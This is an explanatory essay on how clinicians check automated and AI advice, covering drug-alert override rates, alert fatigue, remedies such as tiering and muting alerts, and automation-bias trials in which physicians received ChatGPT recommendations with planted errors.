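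MedGuard is a more extreme case. Two pharmacists reviewed 500 overrides in Taipei and judged 489 inappropriate. One involved a 52-year-old woman with an irregular heartbeat who had received amlodipine, a drug for high blood pressure and angina. Her record listed neither condition. If she had high blood pressure that the physician hadn't recorded, the prescription was right. Poly and colleagues, who are also affiliated with the company behind MedGuard, take the result as evidence that its alerts are accurate, but it could equally be evidence that physicians in a busy clinic don't record every diagnosis.

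### Four possible results

An alert can be right or wrong for the patient, and the physician can override it or follow it. Park and colleagues sorted their 382 alerts in this way:

| | Physician overrode the alert | Physician followed the alert |
|---|---|---|
| Alert wrong for this patient | 340 (sound override) | 8 (followed bad advice) |
| Alert right for this patient | 15 (dismissed a good warning) | 13 (followed good advice) |

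They could not classify the physician's response in the remaining six cases, all of which involved irrelevant alerts.

Two measures summarise the table. The catch rate is the share of the system's wrong outputs that the reviewer notices and corrects, here 340 out of 348, or about 98%, leaving out the six unclear cases. The false override rate is the share of the system's correct outputs that the reviewer wrongly changes, here 15 out of 28, or 54%. The physicians dismissed almost all of the useless alerts, but also more than half of the useful ones.

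Park and colleagues report that 92.4% of the physicians' responses were appropriate. Only 28 of the 382 alerts were relevant, so a physician who dismissed every alert without reading it would have responded appropriately to the other 354, or 92.7%.

The sample limits how far these figures apply elsewhere. Park and colleagues chose 20 alerts that physicians often overrode and left out drug interactions. Their reviewers also agreed only fairly well about whether a response was appropriate. With 28 relevant alerts, a few different judgements would change the false override rate by several points.

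### Two hospitals with the same rate

At each of two hypothetical hospitals, Northside and Southside, physicians receive a total of 1,000 alerts in a month. Of these, 800 are wrong for the patient and 200 are right. Physicians at each hospital override 800 of the 1,000 alerts.

| | Northside: overrode | Northside: followed | Southside: overrode | Southside: followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 wrong alerts | 780 | 20 | 640 | 160 |
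| 200 right alerts | 20 | 180 | 160 | 40 |

At Northside, physicians read the alerts and usually judge them correctly, with a catch rate of 97.5% and a false override rate of 10%. At Southside, physicians dismiss four in five alerts regardless of their content, so both rates are 80%. In a month, they dismiss 160 good warnings, compared with 20 at Northside, and change 160 prescriptions that were fine. Yet the two hospitals have the same overall override rate, 80%.

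Reviewing only the overridden alerts would help less than it seems. At Southside, 640 of the 800 overrides (80%) are appropriate, about the same share that experts have found in some well-run intensive care units. But Southside's share is that high only because 80% of its alerts were wrong. If people dismiss alerts at random, the share of appropriate overrides equals the share of bad alerts.

In a 2014 outpatient study by Nanji and colleagues, prescribers in one health system received 157,483 medication alerts and overrode 82,889, or 52.6%. They overrode allergy alerts and alerts about doses or drugs unsuitable for a patient's kidneys at nearly the same rate, 77.4% and 78.0%. Experts judged about half of a sample of 600 overrides appropriate, but the share was 92% for allergy alerts and 12% for kidney alerts.

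Nanji, Seger and colleagues (2017) studied a 793-bed teaching hospital in *Medication-related clinical decision support alert overrides in inpatients*. Becker's Hospital Review reports that physicians there overrode 73.3% of alerts. About 60% of all overrides were appropriate, but only 2.2% of kidney alert overrides were. A hospital that responded to the overall override rate by showing fewer alerts of every kind would have removed some of its most useful warnings.

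### Reading a very high or very low rate

The two-hospital example follows from a short equation. Let *w* be the share of alerts that are wrong, *c* the catch rate and *f* the false override rate. Then:

override rate = *w* × *c* + (1 − *w*) × *f*

The log gives the left side of the equation, but the right side has three unknowns, so many combinations produce the same override rate. At Northside, 0.8 × 0.975 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.8, and at Southside, 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.8.

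A very high override rate often means the alerts are poor. It can also mean physicians have stopped reading them, perhaps because there are too many. The rate is more informative if a hospital has experts estimate *w*, the share of alerts that are wrong. Suppose they find that 60% of alerts are wrong, and physicians override 90% of all alerts. Even if the physicians overrode every wrong alert, the other 30 percentage points must come from the 40% that were right, so they dismissed at least three quarters of the correct alerts.

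A very low override rate can mean that the advice is good or that nobody is checking it. If 20% of a system's recommendations are wrong and clinicians override 5% of all its recommendations, they have caught at most a quarter of the errors. The same limit applies to how often nurses agree with a triage tool or people approve an agent's actions.

A low override rate is hard to interpret. In one study of intensive care units that *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* covers, clinicians overrode 2.3% of geriatric alerts, which warn about drugs that are risky for older patients, compared with 97.1% of kidney alerts. Experts reviewed a sample of 21 geriatric overrides and judged 14.3% appropriate. They examined only overrides, so nobody knows how often following an alert led a clinician to withhold a drug that the patient needed. The alerts may have been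 unusually good, and clinicians may have been right to follow nearly all of them.

Hospitals can also force the override rate down by making an alert almost impossible to override. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, a review of 69 studies, describes a trial of such an alert for prescribing the blood thinner warfarin together with an antibiotic that interacts with it. The trial ended early because some patients who needed the antibiotic got it late and some physicians stopped warfarin by mistake.

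### Which extra data settle the question

The most useful addition is an expert review of a random sample of both followed and overridden alerts. Suppose pharmacists at each imaginary hospital read 100 charts of each kind. At Southside, they would find about 20 good warnings in each group, which would mean that physicians' choices were unrelated to whether an alert was right. At Northside, they would find two or three good warnings among the overridden alerts and about 90 among the followed ones.

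The Seoul data allow the same test. In the log, 7% of the overridden alerts were relevant, compared with 7.7% of those that physicians had apparently followed, a result similar to Southside's. But after Park and colleagues corrected the log using patients' records, 15 of 355 overridden alerts were relevant (4%), compared with 13 of the 21 that physicians had clearly followed (62%). The physicians did distinguish relevant from irrelevant alerts, but this wasn't visible in the uncorrected log. The corrected figures may somewhat overstate the difference, because the definition of a relevant alert included having helped the physician.

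Patient outcomes are a check on the experts' criteria. Five of the 23 studies in the 2020 review measured harm from drugs, and all five found more harm after inappropriate overrides. This suggests that the experts were identifying real risks, although sicker patients may be both more likely to be harmed and harder to prescribe for safely.

Showing clinicians drug interaction alerts does not necessarily prevent much harm. *The impact of drug-drug interaction alerts on drug-drug interactions and patient harms* (Baysari, Li and colleagues) compared two Australian hospitals that introduced electronic records with interaction alerts to three that introduced them without. The alerts made no significant difference to the rate of clinically relevant interactions or of harm. *Effect of electronic drug-drug interaction alerts on patient and clinician outcomes* (Holbrook, Silva and colleagues, 2025)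 combined eight controlled studies with 43,413 patients in total. The alerts had a modest effect on what clinicians prescribed, but did not significantly reduce the harmful interactions they were meant to prevent. The estimate for these interactions was too imprecise to rule out a worthwhile benefit, since it was compatible with anything from a 44% fall in their odds to a 34% rise.

The review of 69 studies is more favourable to medication alerts in general, with 58 studies reporting better prescribing. Interaction alerts did worse than most other kinds, improving prescribing in 5 of the 10 studies that tested them separately. Most of the studies had weak designs, and only about ten measured what happened to patients.

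Outcome data are slow to gather because harm is rare. Baysari and colleagues found that 200 of 37,229 potential interactions harmed a patient, or about 5 in 1,000. At that rate, if a hospital's reviewers became careless, the hospital could see only a few more injuries in a year and easily attribute them to chance. Reading a few hundred charts would reveal the change much sooner.

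## How alert volume and long shifts wear down checking

If a chart review shows that physicians dismiss more good warnings than they did a year ago, the hospital still has to find out why. The usual explanation is alert fatigue, a decline in proper responses to alerts because there are too many alerts or because too few of them matter. Researchers have used the term for several different problems, although "fatigue" suggests tiredness. A hospital that treats the wrong problem may switch off useful warnings without any benefit.

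### Why a physician stops reading

The physician who closed the warning about fluoxetine and sumatriptan without reading it may have seen five other alerts during the same visit and had no time to sort through them. If overload is the cause, responses should get worse as alerts and complicated patients increase, and recover when the load falls. Responses to good warnings should get worse too, because the physician isn't reading closely enough to tell them from bad ones.

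Alternatively, the physician may have had time to read the warning but learned from hundreds of irrelevant ones not to bother. If so, responses should depend on how often past alerts were right, not on how many there are. A physician would ignore even two alerts a week if they were nearly always wrong, but would keep reading twenty if they were usually right. Psychologists call one version of this probability matching, in which people respond to a signal about as often as responding has been the right choice. The original Epic sepsis model's flags were right about one time in eight, so a nurse who matched probabilities would act on about one flag in eight, without knowing which flags were correct.

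Nurses who monitor patients through wearable sensors seem to learn to disregard alerts. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* covers 48 studies that examined alerts, 30 of which reported mainly negative effects. Frequent false alarms led staff to respond less, and in some hospitals staff turned the alarms off. Staff who ignore alerts may not feel tired by them. One clinician quoted in *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* said that staff did not rely on the record system's alerts, so the alerts caused no fatigue.

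Repetition could have the same effect even if the alert is accurate. A physician who sees the same warning at every refill may stop noticing it. If so, physicians should respond best when an alert is new and less well as it is repeated, and changing its appearance should help for a while.

Finally, the alert may have come at a bad moment. The sumatriptan warning appeared after the physician had chosen a drug. In the same interview study, clinicians described quickly dismissing alerts that appeared as they opened a patient's chart. One had opened the chart with a specific goal, and updating the patient's resuscitation status was not a priority just then. If timing is the problem, the same alert should work better at another point in the visit. Interruptions can also harm the work they interrupt. Litchfield (2025), in *Understanding "Alert Fatigue" in Primary Care*, reviewed nine studies of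 general practitioners' attitudes and found that some saw constant interruption as a risk to patients, although they also valued reminders as a safety net.

### An early attempt to tell the causes apart

In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (2017), Ancker, Edwards and colleagues tested some of these predictions on 112 clinicians at a network of health centres in and around New York. Between 2010 and mid-2013, they received almost 1.3 million reminders, such as prompts to vaccinate a patient, and about 326,000 warnings about drug interactions and allergies. The typical clinician accepted about a fifth of the reminders and almost none of the drug warnings.

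Clinicians' acceptance rate was 30% lower for each additional reminder they received per visit. It was also 10% lower for each five-percentage-point increase in the share of reminders that the same clinician had already seen for the same patient that year. The number of patients or visits a clinician handled in a year made no difference.

A 30% drop in acceptance with each added reminder is large enough to cancel out the benefit of adding one. Suppose a clinician gets three reminders per visit and accepts 20% of them, or 0.6 per visit. With a fourth reminder, acceptance falls to 14%, or 0.56 per visit. With a fifth, it falls to 9.8%, or 0.49 per visit.

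That calculation assumes the extra reminders cause the drop. The study can't show this because it compared different clinicians rather than the same clinician under different loads. Clinicians who received more reminders may have had more complicated patients. Repeats may also be a result of ignoring reminders rather than a cause, since a reminder about a vaccine should stop once the patient has had it.

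To test whether clinicians get used to an alert, Ancker and colleagues followed six new reminders month by month. Acceptance peaked early and then fell for only one, a flu vaccine reminder for older patients, many of whom had probably had the vaccine elsewhere by late in the season. With so few reminders, this is weak evidence against the theory that repetition makes clinicians less responsive. In an earlier trial that Ancker and colleagues cite, responses did decline. Physicians received alerts asking them to refer patients to a research study, and their response rate fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

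The results fit overload best, but they also fit learned disregard. Ancker and colleagues could not have experts judge a million alerts, so they used repeats as a stand-in for uninformative ones. But a repeated alert both adds to a clinician's workload and is more likely to be useless, so this measure can't separate the two explanations. The researchers also had no data on time pressure or interruptions, and a count of yearly visits doesn't show whether a clinician was rushed when a particular alert appeared.

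Alert overload alone can't explain every high override rate. In another study, 461 hospital physicians overrode 93% of the alerts they saw over four days, although they saw an average of only 1.3 a day. Physicians who saw more alerts did not override a noticeably larger share. Better explanations are that physicians had learned to disregard alerts or that most of the alerts deserved to be overridden.

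### How to measure fatigue

A hospital needs a way to measure alert fatigue before it can reduce it. In *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support* (2026), Ray, Wilson and colleagues searched 22 systematic reviews for a measurable definition and found only one, which used the number of alerts as a proxy. By that standard, a hospital with many alerts has alert fatigue even if its physicians handle every alert correctly. Twelve of the reviews reported alert counts and ten reported override rates, but only three reported whether the overrides were appropriate.

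Ray and colleagues argue that a high override rate alone does not show fatigue. If people were dismissing alerts without reading them, we would expect them to override every kind at a similar rate. If they inappropriately override one kind more often than others, they may be misjudging that particular risk, or the alert may be badly designed. The remedy would then be to make the danger clearer. Cutting the number of alerts might not reduce those overrides much and could remove warnings that patients need.

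They apply this reasoning to the outpatient study by Nanji and colleagues, where override rates varied by type of alert, and suggest that prescribers may have underrated interaction warnings in particular. But prescribers overrode allergy and kidney alerts at almost the same rate, although far more of the kidney overrides were inappropriate. For those two types, the same test suggests fatigue, so one hospital system can have both problems.

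Ray and colleagues propose as a better measure a significant, sustained fall from an established baseline in the rate of appropriate responses, after accounting for other possible causes. An appropriate response can be following a good alert or overriding a bad one. A sustained fall is less likely than a brief one to result from a busy winter or a few new staff. They call their proposal hypothetical, and nobody has yet shown that the measure tracks overload or desensitization.

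The rate of appropriate responses can reveal a decline in checking that the override rate misses. In the earlier example of two imaginary hospitals, physicians responded appropriately to 960 of 1,000 alerts at Northside and 680 of 1,000 at Southside. If Northside's physicians gradually became as careless as Southside's, their override rate would stay at 80% throughout, but their rate of appropriate responses would fall from 96% to 68%.

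The measure works less well when almost every alert is wrong. If staff in the Seoul emergency department had started dismissing every alert unread, it would have looked like a small improvement. Hospitals can avoid this by tracking responses to correct alerts separately, although they may need to review many charts to find enough correct alerts.

It is also hard to establish a baseline, because many hospitals have shown interaction alerts for years and their physicians may have stopped reading them long before anyone took a first measurement. Steady results after that would show only that checking had not got worse. The measure is easiest to use with a new system, where the hospital can begin chart reviews in the first weeks.

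### Eight hours with an accurate tool

The SHAKED trial, published in *Nature Medicine* in 2026, followed new decision-support software from the start. SHAKED combines several large language models. *Doctors Stop Using ED AI As Shifts Progress* (Yesil, 2026) reports that the trial covered 1,138 patients over four weeks in two parallel units of a busy emergency department, only one of which had the software. Expert reviewers judged 99 of 100 sampled outputs clinically appropriate, and the researchers found no adverse events.

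Physicians' use of the software nevertheless fell from 68% to 30% over the study. Each additional hour on shift cut by 28% the odds that a physician would open it (odds ratio 0.72).

Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so a 28% fall in the odds is not a 28% fall in use. As an illustration, assume that a physician starts a shift with a 60% chance of opening the tool for a given patient. The odds are 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. After one hour they are 1.5 × 0.72 = 1.08, which is a 52% chance. After eight hours:

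1.5 × 0.72⁸ ≈ 0.108, and 0.108/1.108 ≈ 10%

If the chance starts at 60% and the odds fall by the same proportion every hour, it is about 29% halfway through an eight-hour shift and 10% at the end. The trial's 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio, 0.62 to 0.83, would put the final figure between 3% and 25%.

Yesil attributes the decline to fatigue during shifts. Tiredness is a plausible cause, but other things change over a shift too. Physicians near the end of a shift may take fewer new patients and spend more time finishing work on existing ones, which would leave them less to ask the software. Hours on shift also can't easily explain the fall over the four weeks, unless shifts were getting longer. The novelty may have worn off, or physicians may have noticed that the tool wasn't saving them much time. Patients stayed 4.9 hours on average in both units, and consultations were 9.4 minutes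 shorter in the unit with the software, a difference that could be due to chance.

The physicians still used the tool for some cases. Their odds of using it were about three times as high for radiology consultations, which suggests that they kept it for cases where they expected it to be worth the effort.

The trial measured whether physicians consulted SHAKED, not whether they checked its output, so the results don't establish that tired people stop checking AI. A physician who doesn't open the tool treats the patient as before. The patient misses any benefit from good advice but isn't exposed to unchecked advice. In contrast, a nurse who accepts a recommended triage level without looking at the patient lets any error in it through, as does someone who approves an agent's actions without reading them, a habit known as approval fatigue.

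Late in a long shift, a tired physician might open the software less often but read it just as carefully, or might open it and accept whatever it recommends because that is quicker than thinking the case through. The usage figures fit either possibility. To tell them apart, researchers would need to know how often physicians caught the tool's errors at each hour of the shift. One output in a sample of 100 was inappropriate, so they would need thousands of cases to find enough errors to compare.

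### What hospitals lose when they cut alerts

Most remedies for alert fatigue reduce the number of alerts or make the important ones stand out. Both approaches can also cause clinicians to miss warnings they would otherwise have followed.

One option is to rank alerts by severity. Paterno, Maviglia and colleagues (2009), in *Tiering drug-drug interaction alerts by severity increases compliance rates*, compared two academic hospitals that used the same service to detect drug interactions. Only one displayed alerts differently according to severity. Clinicians there complied with 29% of alerts, compared with 10% at the other hospital. For the most severe alerts, the figures were 100% and 34%.

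The 100% figure is weak evidence about attention, because the hospital with ranking used hard stops for those alerts, which block the order. The figures for moderately severe alerts, 29% and 10%, are better evidence, although two hospitals can differ in many other ways. Ranking keeps every warning on the screen, but a serious interaction that is ranked too low may get less attention than it did before. Hard stops can block treatment that a patient needs, as happened in the warfarin trial that ended early.

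A hospital can go further and turn off lower-ranked alerts. In January 2014, a 400-bed medical centre in Baltimore stopped showing drug interaction alerts of intermediate severity and kept only the severe ones. According to *The Effect of Eliminating Intermediate Severity Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts* (2019), the share of medication orders that set off an alert fell from 25.6% to 16.0%. Among orders with a single alert, prescribers accepted 3.9% of interaction alerts, up from 2.1%.

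The acceptance rate nearly doubled, but the number of accepted alerts fell by more than half. In the five months before the change, prescribers cancelled 398 orders in response to a single interaction alert. In the five months after it, they cancelled 175. Some of the 223 additional cancellations might have been unnecessary, and some might have protected a patient. The researchers did not measure harm, and they acknowledge that the change may have removed some clinically important warnings.

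Prescribers may not have paid any more attention to the remaining alerts, either. The hospital expected the change to remove about three quarters of interaction alerts. If prescribers had always accepted 3.9% of severe alerts and 1.5% of intermediate ones, the combined rate before the change would have been 2.1% (0.25 × 3.9 + 0.75 × 1.5), which matches the observed rate exactly. Removing the intermediate alerts would then have raised the average without changing anyone's behaviour. If the overload theory were right, prescribers with fewer interruptions should also have responded better to other kinds of alert. But acceptance of duplicate-drug alerts stayed at 7.7%, and acceptance of allergy alerts fell from 21.4% to 17.9%.

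Choosing alerts for a particular kind of patient seems to work better than cutting a whole category of alerts. In one trial, nine Dutch intensive care units switched, in random order, to alerts only for drug combinations considered high-risk in intensive care. Staff gave 12% fewer high-risk combinations after adjustment for differences between units and patients. This is stronger evidence than an acceptance rate because it measures what patients received. However, four of the nine units had no interaction alerts beforehand, so part of the benefit may have come from adding alerts rather than removing irrelevant ones. Staff also get no warning about dangerous combinations missing from the list.

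Deciding what to leave off such a list is difficult. van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues (2008), in *Turning Off Frequently Overridden Drug Alerts*, examined a month of overridden alerts at a Dutch hospital and interviewed 18 physicians and 6 pharmacists about which ones to turn off. They found only limited opportunities to do so safely. The Baltimore researchers describe a similar problem with drugs that can disturb the heart's rhythm. Another team found that restricting alerts to the drugs most clearly linked to rhythm disturbances would miss more than half of the patients at risk without making the remaining alerts more accurate.

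Hospitals can also add patient information to an alert so that clinicians can see whether the danger applies. In a six-month randomised trial, 1,029 outpatient physicians received warnings about drug combinations that can raise potassium to dangerous levels. In the intervention group, the warnings included the patient's latest potassium and kidney test results. For high-risk patients, physicians followed 15.3% of the enhanced warnings and 16.8% of the ordinary ones, which is no real difference. For patients at normal risk, they followed 14.6% and 18.6%, respectively. The test results may have reassured physicians about patients with normal readings, but they did not make physicians more likely to act on abnormal ones. If some physicians were wrongly reassured, the added information led to more missed warnings.

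Removing repeats looks cheaper, at least for some alerts. Ancker and colleagues recorded what clinicians did when an alert came back for the same patient within a year. Their percentages give the number of repeats that clinicians accepted, and that a hospital would lose by muting them:

| What the clinician did with the first alert | Accepted per 1,000 repeated reminders | Accepted per 1,000 repeated drug alerts |
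|---|---|---|
| Overrode it | 121 | 1 |
| Accepted it | 481 | 416 |

Clinicians overrode 99.9% of repeat drug alerts that followed an override, so muting those repeats would lose almost none that clinicians would have accepted. Muting reminders after an override would lose more, since clinicians accepted about one in eight of those repeats. Muting repeats of alerts that the clinician had accepted the first time would lose far more. A hospital could therefore mute repeats only after an override, although a careless first override would then silence the later warnings too.

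How long to mute an alert depends on how quickly the risk can change. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* concerns warnings that a patient's genes may affect how they process a common type of painkiller. Clinicians were more likely to override each further alert, perhaps because the patient had already taken the drug without trouble. They were more likely to accept one when over 409 days had passed between prescriptions. The researchers suggest letting clinicians snooze the alert for a year. The patient's genes won't change in that time, but the risk of sepsis can change within hours, which is why muting sepsis alerts for eight hours hid so many useful warnings in the simulation by Tuttle and colleagues.

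Showing alerts beside the chart, where they need no click, seems the gentlest remedy. It avoids interrupting clinicians at the wrong moment, but they may not look at the alerts. *Monitoring the Implementation of Tobacco Cessation Support Tools* reports that clinicians were much more responsive to alerts about helping patients stop smoking when the alerts interrupted them. Postponing an interrupting alert took no less time than completing it, partly because the alert came back. The researchers advise against disabling these interruptions and suggest a longer delay before an alert returns, or a limit of two or three appearances per visit.

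## How a recommendation shifts the clinician's own judgement

Clinicians who do read a recommendation can still give it too much weight. Suppose the woman with the headache mentions that her neck is stiff, a possible sign of bleeding around the brain, and the algorithm recommends level 3. The nurse was leaning towards level 2 but decides that the software has probably taken everything into account.

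This is automation bias. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* describes two forms: commission errors, in which a clinician follows wrong advice despite having information that contradicts it, and omission errors, in which a clinician fails to act because the software gave no prompt. The nurse made a commission error. A ward nurse who sees that a patient is feverish and confused, but waits because no sepsis alert has appeared, makes an omission error.

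### Planting errors on purpose

Researchers can rarely detect automation bias from hospital records, because a nurse who agrees with a wrong recommendation might have reached the same conclusion alone. They therefore write cases with known answers, plant errors in the advice and compare people who received different advice.

Researchers can measure commission errors by giving one group wrong advice and another group none. Suppose 10 of 100 unaided physicians mistake a bleed for a migraine, and 35 of 100 do so after software suggests migraine. The advice then accounts for about 25 of the 35 mistakes, since the other 10 would probably have happened anyway.

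To measure omission errors, researchers have the software flag some dangers in a chart but leave out a serious one. If 60 of 100 physicians notice that danger without the software, but only 45 of 100 notice it with the software running, the omission has led 15 more physicians per 100 to miss it. Experiments with chatbots mostly measure commission errors because chatbots answer every question, although an answer can also leave something out.

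How often an experiment plants errors may also affect how carefully people check the tool. AHRQ describes a related problem, automation complacency, in which people monitor automated systems poorly, especially very reliable ones. People may therefore be more careful in an experiment where every second case contains an error than they would be with a tool that is wrong once in a hundred cases. But an hour-long experiment also gives them little chance to learn where the tool is weak.

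### The trial in Pakistan

Qazi and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, tested 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed 20 hours of training on what large language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically.

The researchers randomly divided the physicians into two groups of 22 and gave everyone the same six written cases and 75 minutes to work through them. For each case, physicians could use their usual reference sources and could consult or ignore a recommendation from ChatGPT-4o, a model that OpenAI has since replaced. One group got unmodified recommendations, while the other got recommendations with errors planted in three of the six. The trial's registration, Lahore University of Management Sciences' *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, specifies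 that these errors should be subtle and clinically significant, but that trained doctors should be able to identify them.

According to *Trust or Verify?* (2025), an earlier registration from Lahore University of Management Sciences, physicians listed three possible diagnoses with the findings for and against each, chose the most likely one and proposed up to three next steps. Three physicians scored the answers without knowing which group each came from, and most parts could earn partial credit. A wrong recommendation could therefore lower the score on several parts, even if the physician reached the right diagnosis.

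The group with error-free advice scored 84.9% on average, and the group with planted errors scored 73.3%. The raw difference is 11.6 percentage points, but Qazi and colleagues report 14.0 points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7) after using a statistical model to adjust for other things that affect scores. With only 22 physicians in each group, random assignment can easily put more of the strong ones in one group. The larger adjusted difference implies that the group with planted errors would have scored slightly higher than the other if both had received the same advice. The raw difference is well inside the confidence interval, so either figure supports the same conclusion.

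For the leading diagnosis alone, accuracy was 90.5% when the advice was error-free and 76.1% when the advice contained planted errors. The adjusted difference was 18.3 percentage points (10.0 to 26.6).

These averages understate the effect of a single piece of bad advice, because half the cases in the second group came with good advice. If both groups did equally well on those three cases, the whole difference came from the other three. Accuracy on the leading diagnosis would then have been about 62% when the advice was wrong, since the average of 90.5% and 62% is roughly 76%. NEJM Clinician, a digest of research for physicians, reports that only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT. The planted errors could not have misled the rest, so the effect on those who did consult it was probably larger.

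The physicians had an average of 12.5 minutes per case, while a triage nurse has three to five minutes for the entire assessment. They also weren't tired from a long shift with the tool. Time pressure and fatigue may worsen automation bias, but it seems to occur without much of either.

### Misled by a machine, or by bad advice?

The comparison group in this trial received good advice rather than none, so the 14-point effect combines the harm from wrong advice with the lost benefit of good advice. Suppose a physician would score 75% on a case alone and 85% with good advice. If the physician recognises that the advice is wrong and ignores it, the score is still 75%. The trial would show a ten-point loss even though the advice misled nobody.

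*The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* measured the benefit of correct feedback and the harm of incorrect feedback separately, by recording people's answers before and after they saw an AI's feedback on an X-ray. Accuracy rose by 13.4 points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 when it was wrong. A study that compared only correct with incorrect feedback would have found a gap of 18.2 points, but only about a quarter of that gap came from incorrect feedback making people less accurate than they were before. Among students, incorrect feedback lowered accuracy by 9.6 points, about twice as much.

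Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu raised a different objection to the trial by Qazi and colleagues. Wrong information misleads people whatever its source, so the effect may not be specific to automation. A physician might have trusted a bad suggestion from a senior colleague just as much. If so, "automation bias" is a misleading name for a general tendency to trust bad advice, and training people about AI might not address it.

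To settle this, a trial would need a group of physicians who receive the same flawed advice but believe it comes from a human colleague. If they score as badly as the physicians who believe it comes from ChatGPT, the objection is right. If they score better, believing that the advice comes from a machine adds to the harm. Another group with no advice would show how much of the harm in either case came from lacking good advice rather than from receiving bad advice.

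*Do as AI say*, an experiment from before ChatGPT, used a similar design. Physicians diagnosed chest X-rays with advice from human experts, but some of the advice was labelled as coming from an AI system. Wrong advice significantly reduced accuracy regardless of the label, although radiologists rated the advice as lower in quality when they thought an AI had produced it.

That result favours Zwaan and colleagues, but the experiment tested only the label. ChatGPT also produces fluent, confident reasoning for any case within seconds, which few colleagues can do. An experiment that uses short notes written by humans can't measure how that reasoning influences clinicians. The source of the advice also matters less to patients than to researchers. A hospital that installs a faulty triage tool exposes every nurse on every shift to the same errors, while a colleague with bad judgement affects fewer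 patients.

### Sixty patients who contradicted the software

*Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested whether physicians who at first accept wrong advice correct themselves once they see how patients do. The 223 physicians in its two experiments mostly failed to learn from those outcomes.

Each physician treated 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. The physicians learned that an AI system had classified each patient as having high or low sensitivity to a new drug. For each patient, the physician decided whether to give the drug, and the screen immediately showed whether the patient recovered. The classification was meaningless. In the first experiment, with 105 physicians, 70% of patients in each group recovered with the drug and 20% recovered without it.

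| | Labelled highly sensitive | Labelled lowly sensitive | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: patients given the drug | 89% | 56% | |
| Experiment 1: rated effectiveness (0–100) | 69.5 | 51 | 50 for both |
| Experiment 2: patients given the drug | 78% | 37% | |
| Experiment 2: rated effectiveness (0–100) | 67.6 | 47.2 | 0 for both |

In the first experiment, physicians judged the drug's effectiveness almost perfectly for patients labelled "lowly sensitive" and overrated it for those labelled "highly sensitive". Their own choices help explain the difference. They left about 13 of the 30 "lowly sensitive" patients untreated and could see that most of those did not recover. But they followed the software and gave the drug to about 27 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients, which left only about three untreated, far too few for the comparison that would have shown the software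 was wrong.

The error also meant fewer recoveries among the fictional patients. The drug raised the chance of recovery by 50 percentage points, so leaving 13 patients untreated led to about 6.6 fewer recoveries, compared with 1.6 fewer in the group that physicians treated more often.

In the second experiment, with 118 physicians, the drug had no effect, and 70% of patients recovered with or without it. Physicians still gave it much more often to patients with the favourable label, and rated it moderately effective for both groups. The label can explain why the ratings differed, but not why the lower one was 47 instead of zero. People tend to credit a treatment when most patients get better anyway, even when no software is involved.

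Vinas and colleagues found the same pattern in an earlier version of the study, in which anonymous internet users did the task and the classification was not explicitly presented as AI-based. The two studies are not a controlled comparison, because the participants differed as well as the description, but there is no sign in them that the word "AI" was necessary. Physicians who rated the system as more reliable did not follow its labels more closely, so asking staff whether they trust a tool may be a poor way to find out whether they over-rely on it.

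The task was much simpler than medicine. Physicians knew nothing about the patients except the label, and nobody told them whether the system had been validated, so it was sensible to follow the labels at first. The treatment figures are averages over all 60 patients, so they don't show whether physicians followed the labels less towards the end. The ratings physicians gave after the last patient are better evidence that they had not learned. In practice, physicians rarely see a clear outcome within seconds of a decision, which makes it harder to learn from experience, but they also have far more information with which to question a label.

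### Training and experience

Twenty hours of training did not prevent automation bias in the trial by Qazi and colleagues. Every participant had the training, so the trial can't show whether it helped. Untrained physicians might have lost the same 14 points, or more. To find out, researchers would have to randomly assign physicians to training or no training, then give them all the same flawed advice.

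General teaching about AI's weaknesses may also be the wrong kind of training, because a physician who knows that language models make mistakes still has to work out whether a particular recommendation is wrong. Hayden, Blanco and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, found that medical students gained most from AI when their own diagnoses were weakest, but did not seem able to tell whether its influence was helpful or harmful. They suggest combining coursework with practice cases and a discussion afterwards.

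Knowledge of the medical task seems to offer more protection. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%, a much smaller drop, though they still got more than half of the misleading cases wrong.

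### A warning beside the advice

A hospital could also attach a warning to the advice itself. Lahore University of Management Sciences' *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes a follow-up trial designed to test this with a newer model, ChatGPT-5.1. All physicians again get six cases, with errors in three of the recommendations. Half also see two prompts: a reminder of how often ChatGPT is right on standard medical tests, and a coloured signal for the particular case.

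Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 each rate their confidence in the recommendation, and the average determines the colour of the signal the physician sees. The signal is red if the average is below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it is above that but below 100%, and green only if all three ratings are 100%. For example, if ChatGPT's usual accuracy is 80% and the ratings are 95%, 90% and 40%, the average is 75% and the signal is red.

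Unlike the general reminder, the signal gives physicians a reason to check one case more closely than another. This helps only if the colour is right. A red signal beside a correct recommendation may lead a physician to reject it. A green signal beside a wrong recommendation is more dangerous, because it removes a reason to check when the physician needs one, and the physician then has two automated opinions to overrule instead of one.

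How often all three models are fully confident in a wrong recommendation depends on whether they make the same mistakes. If each is fully confident in 10% of wrong recommendations and their errors are unrelated, all three will be fully confident in only 0.1% of them. If they all fail on the same cases, all three will be fully confident in 10%. Models that learned from much of the same text will probably share some errors. In this design, GPT-5.1 also rates advice from ChatGPT-5.1.

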